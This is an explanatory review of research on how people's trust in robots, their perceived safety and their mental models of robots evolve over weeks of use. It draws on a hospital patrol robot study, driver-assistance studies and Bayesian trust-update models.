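# How people's trust in a robot and their sense of safety change over long-term interaction

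## Trust, perceived safety and the mental model of a robot

People who work or live beside a robot form expectations about what it will do, and they revise those expectations as they see more of it. Their trust in the robot, their sense of safety near it, and the judgements they give when asked whether it behaves well also change. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied these changes with robot arms, domestic robots, drones and cars. The changes matter most where a robot stays with the same people for weeks or months, and where it adjusts its behaviour to what those people tell it.

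For example, a worker might share an assembly bench with a robot arm that picks parts from a tray and passes them across for the worker to fit together. On the first day, the worker does not know how far the arm reaches or whether it slows down near a hand, so they lean back and wait for it to stop each time the gripper comes over. When one fast pass comes within a hand's breadth of their forearm, they press the stop button. Two months later, the arm makes the same pass at the same speed, but the worker is already reaching for the part and does not look up.

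If nobody has altered the arm in the meantime, the difference lies in the worker. The worker may expect fewer dropped parts, feel less threatened, have learned where the arm always stops, or be in more of a hurry.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a robot will do what is needed in a situation where the person could be harmed or let down. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) similarly defines trust in automated systems in general as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The question of trust does not arise for a visitor who watches a robot arm from the corridor, because the visitor does not depend on it and so is not vulnerable to its failure.

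Reliance is how a person acts on that expectation, such as by letting the arm carry on or taking over from it. Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a machine on. A worker who trusts the arm completely may still fetch a part by hand because the tray is close. Another worker may distrust the arm but let it run because the day's quota leaves no time for anything else. How often people take over from a robot is therefore only indirect evidence of how much they trust it.

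Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in a 1995 paper on trust between people, instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention to act. *Trust Us*, an analysis of these two much-cited definitions, connects them by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk to form that intention. This is useful because it specifies how the sense of danger affects the intention to act. With the same opinion of the arm's competence, the worker might reach out early for a plastic cap but keep their hands back and wait for a blade.

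Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the robot can do. If the arm drops one part in fifty, a worker who expects one drop in five hundred overtrusts it, and a worker who expects one in five undertrusts it, which Lee and See call distrust. They linked overtrust to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They linked distrust to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Calibration can change while trust stays the same, for example if the arm's gripper wears out and the drop rate climbs to one in ten but the worker's expectation doesn't change.

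Trust can match a robot's overall capability and still be wrong for particular tasks. A robot arm may handle metal brackets well and soft tubing badly, and a worker with one general opinion of it will trust it too little with the brackets and too much with the tubing. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how well trust distinguishes between such functions. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the arm's capability over time, whether from moment to moment or only over the long term.

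### Physical safety and perceived safety

Physical safety is how likely the robot is to injure someone and how badly, regardless of how safe people feel. In *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021) quote one definition from Haddadin and Croft: "ensuring that only mild contusions may occur in worst case scenarios". Perceived safety is a person's judgement of how safe they are near the robot. Rubagotti and colleagues surveyed 114 papers on perceived safety and found no unified terminology. Some researchers write about psychological or mental safety, while others measure comfort, stress, fear or surprise, and a result about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

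Physical safety is necessary for a person to work safely with a robot, but Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* that it is not enough. Their example is a robot that moves a sharp tool at high speed close to a person. Even if the control system reliably prevents injury, the person would be under constant stress. It is more dangerous when a person feels safe beside a robot that is not, as can happen when its collision sensor fails without the person knowing.

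Perceived safety can also change with the task, even with the same robot. In an earlier video study by Akalin's group, participants commented that they would feel safer with a robot that looked for an object at home than with one that reminded them about an important medication. Only 27 of the 124 participants left comments, so this is weak evidence that context matters. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), which represents each participant's sense of safety as a numerical parameter, found that people who felt calm and comfortable and found the robot predictable also perceived it as safer.

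Trust and perceived safety overlap and are often confused. Rubagotti and colleagues separate trust that a robot will not harm anyone, which is close to perceived safety, from trust that it will complete its task. Someone who feels unsafe can still have a high level of the second kind of trust. For example, a worker may be sure that every part will arrive and still flinch at each delivery. Participants in *ExpressMM* (2026), a study of a robot that handles objects near people, gave roughly this mix of answers. They rated the robot as useful and its actions and intentions as easy to understand, but they were neutral about comfort and safety and had reservations about trusting it to hold objects safely. Understanding the robot's intentions apparently did not make them feel safe near it.

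In *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), a wheeled humanoid robot drove towards 28 people, twice each, from 3.70 metres away, and each person said "stop" when they started to feel uncomfortable. Average trust rose from 5.10 on a seven-point scale before the first approach to 5.54 after the second, and the average stopping distance fell from 0.35 to 0.19 metres. However, people who trusted the robot more did not tend to let it come closer. The correlation between trust and distance was 0.01 on the first approach and 0.17 on the second, whereas the expected link would have produced a negative correlation. With so few participants, only a correlation of about 0.40 or more would have reached significance, so the study could have missed a modest link. The robot's height also complicated the comparison, since people kept the taller version further away on the first approach.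 Still, the result is a reason not to infer trust from the distance a person keeps, or distance from trust.

### The mental model

By learning the arm's habits, the worker has formed a mental model, an internal picture of how the robot works that a person uses to predict what it will do. People need one because they cannot see the robot's workings directly and have to infer them from how it behaves. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) call this condition "epistemic vulnerability" in *Trust as Extended Control*.

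Inference of this kind can easily go wrong. The worker notices that the arm slows down as it nears an outstretched hand, and concludes that it detects hands. That may be right, but the arm may instead slow down at the end of every movement, which is usually where the hand is. Both explanations fit everything the worker has seen so far. They lead to different predictions only when a hand strays into the middle of the path, where the arm would not brake unless it detected hands.

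Some authors treat the mental model and trust as nearly the same thing. For instance, *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes the trust people learn from experience as a dynamic mental model of how trustworthy a system is. Separating the two is more helpful here, because a more accurate model can raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. If a technician explains that the arm cannot detect hands, the worker's model immediately becomes more accurate. The worker may still expect the parts to arrive as reliably as before, but feel much less safe.

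Lee and See describe how people's mental model of a machine informs their trust in it. People consider what the machine has done so far (its performance), how it operates (its process) and why its designers built it (its purpose), and they infer one from another. For example, they may infer from a run of successful deliveries that a robot's mechanism is sound, or use what they know of the mechanism to predict how the next delivery will go. Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these kinds of information is sturdier than trust based on one. However, much of their evidence comes from studies of trust between people, and they warn that a machine has no intentions of its own, only those of its designers.

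### What a person brings to the first meeting

The worker already had some trust in the robot on the first day. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, examined 127 experiments from 101 papers and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and *Trust in automated vehicles* lists weather, light, road conditions, the current manoeuvre and the driver's self-confidence among the influences on it. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. It is divided into initial learned trust, which a person holds before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

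Initial learned trust can come from a safety briefing, a colleague's stories or the manufacturer's video, and it can be quite strong. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose began with high trust in it, before they had seen how it performed. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) showed about 80 people videos of machines such as autonomous vehicles performing well or badly. The viewers' trust shifted although none of them encountered the machines in person. They could see one another's reactions as they watched, so some of the shift may have come from those reactions rather than the videos.

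It is harder to say how much of this early trust lasts once people interact with the robot. Among Miller and colleagues' participants, those who felt more anxious beforehand trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.59), and this correlation weakened to −0.31 by the second approach. That fits the idea that people gradually base their trust more on experience and less on feeling, but in a sample of 28, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

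### The loop between person and robot

The pieces fit together in a loop, which for the worker and the arm runs as follows.

1. The worker has an expectation, for example that the arm will stay well clear of an outstretched hand.
2. An encounter puts the expectation to the test: the arm comes across with a part.
3. The pass confirms what the worker expected, or it surprises the worker by coming faster or closer.
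4. The worker revises the mental model, and with it perhaps trust and perceived safety.
5. The worker behaves differently, by leaning back or reaching in sooner, and gives different feedback. Feedback is any signal from a person that a robot learns from, such as a rating, a choice between two behaviours, a correction or a stop.
6. If the arm can learn, it changes too. It treats the feedback as evidence about a reward function, a numerical description of what the worker wants, and alters its speed or path. The next pass is then a new pass, and the worker meets it with a new expectation.

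The middle of the loop depends on surprise. Miller and colleagues work from a framework in which new information changes learned trust to the extent that it departs from what the person expected, so a hundredth clean delivery should change the worker's trust less than the first. Schoeller and colleagues, in a theoretical account borrowed from neuroscience, add that people can get rid of a surprise by changing their beliefs or by acting on the world so that it does not come back. For example, the worker can learn that the arm always swings wide on the left, or move the tray. Surprise also bears directly on perceived safety, since Rubagotti and colleagues cite work in which people who were startled by a device's reactions felt less safe with it.

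The loop can stall because, as Lee and See point out, people who do not trust a machine tend not to use it and so see little that could change their minds. This holds especially for machines that carry out physical actions, because people can watch them work only by letting them work. Two workers who start with nearly the same trust may therefore end up with very different levels of it. If one is just willing enough to let the arm deliver parts, she sees it succeed and trusts it more, while a slightly warier coworker fetches the parts by hand and learns nothing about the arm.

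The last step, where the robot changes, is the least developed for safety. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) observes that most safety research on collaborative robots deals only with physical safety, and that designers consider users' preferences about the task but not about safety standards. It proposes a design that would include both. Such a robot would adapt to the worker while the worker adapts to it, which makes the worker's reactions harder to interpret. If the worker reacts more calmly when the robot's arm passes quickly, the arm's movement may have improved or the worker may have got used to it.

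Three research traditions have contributed to this picture. Work on trust and reliance began with automation, in studies of trained operators who supervised machines in simulated and real process plants, in aircraft cockpits and on ships' bridges. Human-robot interaction adopted many of those ideas, as Rhim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) describe in *The dynamic nature of trust*, while robot arms moved out of factories that only trained staff could enter and began to make coffee for customers and assist people with disabilities. That move drew attention to physical closeness and perceived safety. Robot learning, the newest of the three, contributed the idea of using human judgements as data from which a machine can learn what people want. Rhim and colleagues argue that trust is a process and that researchers should study it as one, yet most experiments on trust in robots still consist of a single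 session. Such a session covers a few turns of the loop, whereas the worker at the bench goes through thousands in two months.

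## What people learn about a robot over weeks, and what they only think they learn

After two months at the bench, the worker would probably say that they understand the robot arm. A researcher could check this by asking the worker to predict what the arm will do in a particular situation, such as when a hand strays into its path, and comparing the prediction with what the arm does. The accuracy of such predictions measures objective understanding, which is how accurate a person's mental model is. The researcher could also ask the worker how well they understand the arm. The answer measures subjective understanding, which is how accurate a person thinks their mental model is.

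Researchers call the prediction task forward simulation. Somebody has to choose the situations and establish what the robot would do in each, and the score depends on which situations they choose. A self-rating takes only one question, and some studies have used it instead of a test. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) tracked both among the staff of a hospital ward for five weeks to find out how the measures are related.

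In an earlier framework, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) separated the completeness of a mental model (how much of the robot's behaviour a person knows about) from its correctness (how accurate that knowledge is). A visitor who knows only that a security robot moves by itself and protects their privacy has a very incomplete but correct model. Because people generally believe they understand things more deeply than they do, the researchers expected perceived understanding to start too high and fall with experience, but on the ward it started low and rose.

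### A patrolling robot on a hospital ward

The ward was a rehabilitation unit in Spain where elderly patients stay for weeks or months. A wheeled robot patrolled the rooms day and night and alerted staff by phone when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. Whoever pressed "I handle it" dealt with the alert, and staff could press another button for an explanation. They also scheduled the patrols and freed the robot when it got stuck.

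Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants filled in a questionnaire before they had any contact with the robot, again after a hands-on tutorial, and then weekly, for a total of 105 completed questionnaires. Each contained six multiple-choice questions about the robot, with five options per question. For every answer, participants also rated how sure they were on a seven-point scale and said whether it came from the tutorial, using the robot, the explanation button, a colleague or a guess. Gebellí and colleagues scored both the answers and the certainty ratings from 0 to 1.

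They then divided the questions by whether a given person could have learned the answer. Two questions were about what happens when someone presses "I handle it", which the tutorial covered. People who worked alongside the robot could see what it did after a closed-door alert and what to do when something blocked its way, but they had to request an explanation to find out how it detected a standing person or a closed door. So one nurse might have been able to learn an answer that another could not. If someone becomes surer of an answer they had no way to learn, the added confidence cannot come from knowing more.

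The table gives average scores for the tutorial and for time worked, and correlations for hours of use. Gebellí and colleagues estimated hours of use from the time each person was logged in to the phone app. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Before and after the tutorial (19 people) | Up to one week of work, and a month or more | Correlation with hours of use (67 questionnaires) |
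|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective, learnable | 0.14 to 0.53* | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.62* |
| Subjective, unlearnable | 0.16 to 0.41* | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.30* |
| Objective, learnable | 0.13 to 0.42* | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Objective, unlearnable | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.17 | −0.40* |

The tutorial increased people's knowledge of what it covered, but it also made them much more confident about what it did not cover. Staff who had spent more hours logged in felt they understood the robot better, including the parts they could not have learned about. They gave fewer correct answers about those parts, and their answers about the parts they could learn about were not significantly better.

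The scores were also low. Random guessing among five options is right 20% of the time, so after a month or more the staff did no better than chance on the unlearnable questions. They had little knowledge to lose, so the scores more likely fell because some of them settled on a plausible wrong answer. For example, the robot reported a closed door when it could find no free path into the room, but a nurse might well assume that it recognised the door's flat surface, which was one of the wrong options. A nurse who settled on that answer would always be wrong, and so would score worse than by guessing afresh each week. Gebellí and colleagues similarly attribute the fall to robot behaviour that does not match people's intuitions.

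The sources people gave for their answers fit this account. Before the tutorial, most said they were guessing. Over the following weeks, those who felt fairly sure or very sure increasingly said their answers came from using the robot. But participants said many of the answers they gave with middling confidence were still guesses. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that as people become more confident in using the robot, they feel they understand it better in general, and that this feeling stays strong until something shows them what they do not know.

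### How much the ward study can support

The evidence from the tutorial is the strongest, because it compares the same 19 people before and after a single event. The evidence about use is weaker, because holidays and changing shifts meant that only about 15 people completed each round of questionnaires, and not always the same ones. The comparison by weeks worked showed no significant effect on either kind of understanding, although confidence rose by about as much for unlearnable features as for learnable ones. Gebellí and colleagues take the lack of an effect as a sign that using the robot matters more than sharing a building with it, but the study may have been too small to detect an effect of time.

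The correlations with hours of use are based on 67 questionnaires counted as separate data points, but these came from at most 31 people, many of whom answered several times. Two questionnaires from the same nurse are likely to be similar, so they provide less information than two from different nurses. With 31 independent data points, a correlation would need to reach about ±0.36 to be significant. The correlations of 0.62 and −0.40 would still be significant, but the 0.30 for confidence about unlearnable features would not. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already felt confident may have chosen to use the robot more.

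Once someone had attended the tutorial and worked alongside the robot, only the two questions about how it detected people and doors could still count towards the unlearnable score. The finding is therefore about hidden mechanisms and may not hold for other things that people don't know about a robot. Asking the same questions every week may also have affected the result, because a question can feel familiar by the fifth time even if nobody has revealed the answer.

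*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025), by the same team, followed the ward for longer. The robot returned for two more weeks after a three-week break for repairs and holidays. By the end, the staff's objective and subjective understanding were both significantly higher than before the tutorial, so they had learned something overall. Subjective understanding was also significantly higher than objective understanding by then, although the two scores had not differed significantly before the tutorial. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because a self-rating of 0.6 and a test score of 0.6 do not represent the same amount of understanding. Gebellí and colleagues advise comparing the trends and treating direct comparisons with caution.

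### What other long-running studies found

A longer study of drivers found a similar gap between knowledge and confidence. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead. Six times over six months, the drivers took the same test on what the system does and where it fails, and rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers. Average knowledge rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, a marginally significant change, while confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1%, which was clearly significant. Most drivers already knew what the system could do. The improvement came from questions about its limitations, where scores rose from 57.5% to 65.9%.

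Individual drivers differed widely from these averages. Carney and colleagues sorted the drivers into four groups by their final knowledge and confidence. Among the 18 who ended with strong knowledge, knowledge scores had risen by 15 points in one group and 25 in the other. Another 12 drivers ended with weak knowledge and high confidence. Their knowledge scores had fallen by 3.6 points while their confidence had risen by 18.5. The grouping exaggerates the contrast, because anyone who happened to do well on the last test was more likely both to land in a strong group and to show an improvement. Still, a third of the drivers were confident and poorly informed after half a year of ownership.

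Drivers' objective understanding of adaptive cruise control matters because the system can fail to respond to a hazard. Carney and colleagues put 27 of the drivers in a simulator where the system ignored a slow motorcycle, a car at the edge of the lane and a set of roadworks. Within this group, test scores did not predict how soon drivers braked or steered. When the researchers added participants from an earlier study, some with much stronger and some with much weaker mental models, drivers with higher scores reacted sooner in all three situations.

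*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a dissertation, reports that drivers who started with a wrong or incomplete picture of a system moved towards a realistic one as they used it. This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to, because a driver who expects the car to slow down for a motorcycle finds out within seconds if it does not, whereas nothing on the ward showed a nurse how the robot recognised a door.

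The situations people encounter while using a system can matter more than how long they use it. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) compared new users who had ordinary exposure to driver assistance with others who had enhanced exposure. The ordinary group needed four sessions to reach the understanding that the enhanced group had after one. The foundation recommends introducing new users to a range of situations, on the road or in training.

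Few studies have followed users of other robots in this way. *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack* (Rueben, Klow and colleagues, 2021) is an early long-term field study of how people work out what a robot can perceive and which rules it follows. The study was qualitative and meant to generate hypotheses, so it does not show how quickly people's accuracy improves.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six blind people who used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum over three weeks. At first the participants requested descriptions of their surroundings out of curiosity, but later they requested them when they needed particular information. In noisy or crowded places, they increasingly let the robot ask people to move, but they continued to speak for themselves in quiet ones. They had evidently learned when the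 robot was useful to them. The study did not test whether they could predict the robot's behaviour, so their mental models may or may not have become more accurate.

People do not always feel that they understand a robot better after interacting with it again. In *Train your robot in AR*, an exploratory study in which people taught a robot tasks through augmented reality, participants' ratings of their own understanding stayed stable between the first and second interactions. Two short interactions may not be enough to build the familiarity people develop over weeks on a ward.

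### Why wrong beliefs survive

*Singing the Body Electric* (2024), a study of how a robot's body shapes people's expectations, notes that people can keep a wrong mental model of a robot's capabilities even after interacting with it. This happens because many encounters turn out as the wrong model predicts, so they can't correct it.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose the worker at the bench thinks it four times as likely that the arm detects hands as that it simply slows down at the end of every movement. Each new observation should change these odds as follows:

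odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the arm detects hands ÷ its probability if the arm only slows at the end)

The arm is equally likely to slow down near a hand at the end of its path under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the arm detects hands are still four to one after a thousand such passes. Suppose a hand then strays into the middle of the path and the arm does not brake. If the probability of this is 0.05 for an arm that detects hands and 0.95 for one that does not, a single pass lowers the odds to about one to five.

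A worker who reasoned perfectly would be no surer after the thousand uninformative passes. The ward staff apparently did become surer, perhaps because they took the robot's routine operation as a sign that they understood it.

Some beliefs go untested because the events that would test them are rare. Three patients fell while the robot was deployed on the ward, and it detected none of the falls because it was idle or in other rooms. Staff still said the robot gave them "peace of mind". Nobody fell on most nights, and on those nights a robot that could not detect falls would have behaved the same as one that could.

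People also don't always seek out evidence that is available to them. Ward staff requested an explanation after 12% of the alerts about the robot's own failures, which they had to fix, but after only 1% of the alerts about patients and doors. One participant said they were not interested in explanations for the second type. Explanations can correct a mental model only if people see them, and the staff had little practical reason to ask how the detection worked.

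Avoidance can sustain distrust, and it makes some wrong beliefs harder to correct than others. A worker who wrongly believes that a robot arm cannot detect hands will never put a hand in its path and see it brake. The opposite mistake is more dangerous but easier to discover, because a worker who expects the arm to brake may reach into its path. Unfounded fear of a robot can therefore outlast unfounded confidence in situations that come up often. Either belief can also affect the feedback that the worker gives the robot.

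Staying away from a robot does not necessarily make people overconfident, however. One member of the ward staff left the robot to colleagues and hardly used it, yet their self-rating was well in line with their test score.

Even a correct belief can fade if nothing reinforces it. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 drivers read the owner's manual for adaptive cruise control and then drive the same route ten times within two months. Limitations the drivers had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of these limitations periodically.

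On the ward, one participant tested the robot by lying down on the floor to see whether it would raise an alert. It did not, and the participant told the researchers that "we no longer have confidence in it". One staged fall is limited evidence of how well the robot detects falls, but it was a more direct test than any number of nights on which nobody fell.

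## How trust is updated after each success and failure

Most failures are less dramatic than the staged fall that the hospital robot missed, and they come mixed with successes. The worker at the bench sees the arm drop a bracket after a morning of successful deliveries and trusts it a little less, but may trust it as much as before by the end of the week. Several researchers have written formulas that calculate a person's trust after a task from their trust before it and how the task went. A robot could use such a formula to estimate how much someone trusts it without asking, and some planning methods do this. Experiments can also test the formulas' predictions, such as whether it matters when in a session a failure occurs.

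### Trust as a time series and as a hidden state

Lee and Moray published the earliest of the main models in 1992. It came out of experiments in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could either leave the work to automatic controllers or do it by hand. In the model, an operator's trust on each trial depends on their trust on the previous trial, on how well the task went and on whether the automation failed. In outline:

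trust now = a × trust before + b × performance − c × fault + random variation

Researchers estimate the constants a, b and c from operators' ratings. If a is 0.6 and a fault takes 10 points off an operator's trust, then one trial later trust is still 6 points lower than it would have been without the fault, then 3.6, then about 2. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports this kind of delay, with the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. A version of the model accounted for 60% or more of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation (how they divided the work), but it needed their confidence in their own manual control as well as trust, and it allowed for individual biases.

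In this model, a fault of a given size always lowers trust by the same amount, whether it occurs on the operator's first or five-hundredth trial. The formula also needs an initial trust rating.

Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo, 2015) instead treats trust as a hidden quantity that a computer can estimate from what the person does. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes the setting, in which a supervisor watches an autonomous robot and occasionally takes over. The model assigns a probability to each possible level of trust. These probabilities shift toward higher trust when the robot performs well and toward lower trust when it performs badly, and the supervisor's behaviour then provides further evidence. For example, a supervisor might take over in 10% of situations when their trust is high and 40% when it is low. If high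 and low trust are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes low trust four times as likely as high trust after a single takeover.

Xu fitted the model to each person separately. This matters because some supervisors may take over from the robot much more readily than others. Even so, if a supervisor had taken over only in alarm in the data used to fit the model, the model would underestimate their trust when they later took over out of boredom.

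### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, start from a person who is unsure how often the robot succeeds. Let x be the robot's true chance of success on any task. A Beta distribution describes how plausible the person finds each value of x between 0 and 1, using two positive numbers, α and β:

plausibility of x ∝ x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

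When the robot succeeds, Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by x, the probability of a success, which raises α by one. When the robot fails, the rule multiplies it by 1 − x, which raises β by one. α and β are therefore running counts of successes and failures, and their starting values represent what the person believed before the first task. Guo and Yang take the distribution's average, α ÷ (α + β), as the person's trust.

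People do not necessarily give a success and a failure equal weight, so Guo and Yang replaced the steps of one with two weights that can differ between people:

- after a success, α grows by w_s
- after a failure, β grows by w_f

Suppose the worker at the bench starts with counts of 6 and 4, which gives a trust of 0.60, and that each success adds 1 to the first count and each failure adds 3 to the second. Ten clean deliveries raise the first count to 16 and trust to 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. One dropped part then raises the second count to 7, and trust falls to 16 ÷ 23, or about 0.70. That failure cancels about half of the trust gained from the first ten deliveries, but the worker needs to see twelve more clean deliveries before trust returns to 0.80 (28 ÷ 35).

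The number of successes needed to make up for one failure follows from the formula. Trust returns to its old level when the two counts are back in their old ratio, which takes

(w_f ÷ w_s) × trust ÷ (1 − trust)

successes. With these weights, that is 3 successes for someone whose trust was 0.50, 12 at 0.80 and 27 at 0.90. People who trust a robot highly therefore take the longest to return to where they were.

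### The three regularities behind the model

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three patterns found in earlier experiments. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) calls them continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation.

Continuity means that trust at one moment depends strongly on trust the moment before, as Lee and Moray found. In the Beta model, each task adds to existing counts, so trust changes from its previous level.

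A failure usually changes trust more than a success does, which is called negativity bias. A larger weight on failures is one cause, but a failure can also have a larger effect when the weights are equal. Suppose the worker's counts are 16 for successes and 4 for failures, and both weights are 1. A success would raise trust from 0.80 to 0.81, while a failure would lower it to 0.76, a change four times as large. Trust that is already high can fall further than it can rise, so a sharp reaction to a failure does not by itself show that the person weighs failures more heavily. Fitting the weights to people's ratings over many tasks gives better evidence. When Guo and Yang did this, most participants had a larger weight for failures.

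Stabilisation means that trust changes less and less as a person gains experience with the same robot. After a few hundred deliveries, the worker's counts might be 160 and 40. Trust is again 0.80, but a dropped part now lowers it only to 0.79. The worker would still need twelve clean deliveries to return to 0.80, but might not notice such a small loss.

If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, the initial counts eventually stop mattering and trust settles at

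r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights, trust settles at r, so it is perfectly calibrated. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. If this means the person expects the robot to succeed three times in four, they will undertrust it however long they work with it. But a rating of 0.75 on a trust scale need not mean that, because people may use the scale to express something other than a probability.

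Stabilisation also makes trust slow to follow a real change in the robot. After a thousand deliveries with one part in fifty dropped, the worker's trust would be about 0.94. If the gripper then wore out and the arm began to drop one part in ten, fifty more deliveries would lower trust only to 0.93. Guo and Yang list the assumption that a robot's ability stays constant as a limitation. Real workers might well notice five drops in fifty deliveries and revise their opinion much faster than this calculation predicts.

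### Does it matter when a failure happens?

According to Guo and colleagues, after N tasks the first count has grown by w_s times the number of successes, and the second by w_f times the number of failures. The final counts depend only on these totals, so final trust is the same whether a failure comes at the start or the end. The table shows a session of eleven tasks with the same starting counts and weights as before.

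| | Trust after task 1 | After task 6 | After task 11 | Average over the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Failure on the first task | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Failure on the last task | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

An early failure lowers trust for the rest of the session, while a late one hardly affects average trust over the session. An experimenter should therefore find a large difference between the two when asking about trust throughout the session, but no difference when asking only at the end.

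In the time-series model, by contrast, if each trial carries over only 60% of the previous trial's trust, a failure on the first of eleven tasks has almost no effect by the end, while one on the last task has its full effect. People asked at the end should therefore report lower trust after a late failure than after an early one.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) at the University of Massachusetts Lowell had people operate a robot and placed periods of low reliability at different points in the run. These periods affected the operators' trust, and how often and when they switched the robot's autonomy mode.

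Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust during the run as well as afterwards in a follow-up study, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. Slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, describe the design (*Designing Robots for Humans*). Operators had to keep the robot on the correct path, avoid hitting objects, do secondary tasks and finish quickly, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people received no information about the robot's confidence in its own performance, and 16 others did. The researchers compared a questionnaire after each run with the area under the curve of trust ratings given during the run, which corresponds to the average in the table.

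Early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones, but questionnaires given afterwards did not show the trust that operators had lost early on. The Beta model would predict the effect of timing. The questionnaire result fits it less well, because the model never discounts old failures, so someone who saw an early failure should still end with less trust than someone who saw none (0.70 against 0.81 in the table). A model in which failures count for less over time would explain the questionnaire result more easily. However, the groups were small enough that a questionnaire could have missed a real difference, and people tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a run when they look back on it.

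More recent studies have not settled the matter. *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a humanoid companion robot, Care-O-bot 4, made errors at the beginning or the end of repeated interactions. Both early and late errors were associated with a loss of trust, but this doesn't show whether the two losses were equal. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator and varied whether the car malfunctioned. A clear test of the Beta model would need the same repeated measurements, with the malfunction early for some drivers and late for others.

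The Lowell experiments revealed two further problems for models of this kind. In the 2012 study, operators' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which a model cannot represent if its only inputs are the robot's successes and failures. In the 2013 study, displaying the robot's confidence affected when operators handed over control but not how much they trusted the robot. A model that infers trust from takeovers could therefore wrongly attribute the display's effect to a change in trust.

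### How well the models predict individuals

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones for about an hour. The participants steered the drones with a joystick while checking camera images for threats, and could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants reported how much they trusted the drones.

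To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang first learned typical starting counts and weights from the other 38. They adjusted these using the person's first ten ratings, and then updated them with one further rating every ten trials. They ran the time-series model and OPTIMo on the same data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical errors were:

- Beta model: 0.072
- Lee and Moray's time-series model: 0.101
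- OPTIMo: 0.139

The Beta model was significantly more accurate than the other two. However, the comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance and left out people's interventions, the main evidence OPTIMo was designed to use.

The test was also not fully independent of the model. It used data from an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, which was also Guo and Yang's source for the finding that trust stabilises. Because the model was designed around that finding, it had an advantage on this dataset.

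Much of the model's accuracy depended on asking people to rate their trust from time to time. With a rating every second trial, the error fell to 0.059, and with one every 25 trials it rose to 0.085. Increasing the number of practice ratings at the start from five to forty made less difference, lowering the error from 0.076 to 0.068. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simplest forecast, that a person's trust will stay at their last rating. That forecast might do quite well if trust settles early.

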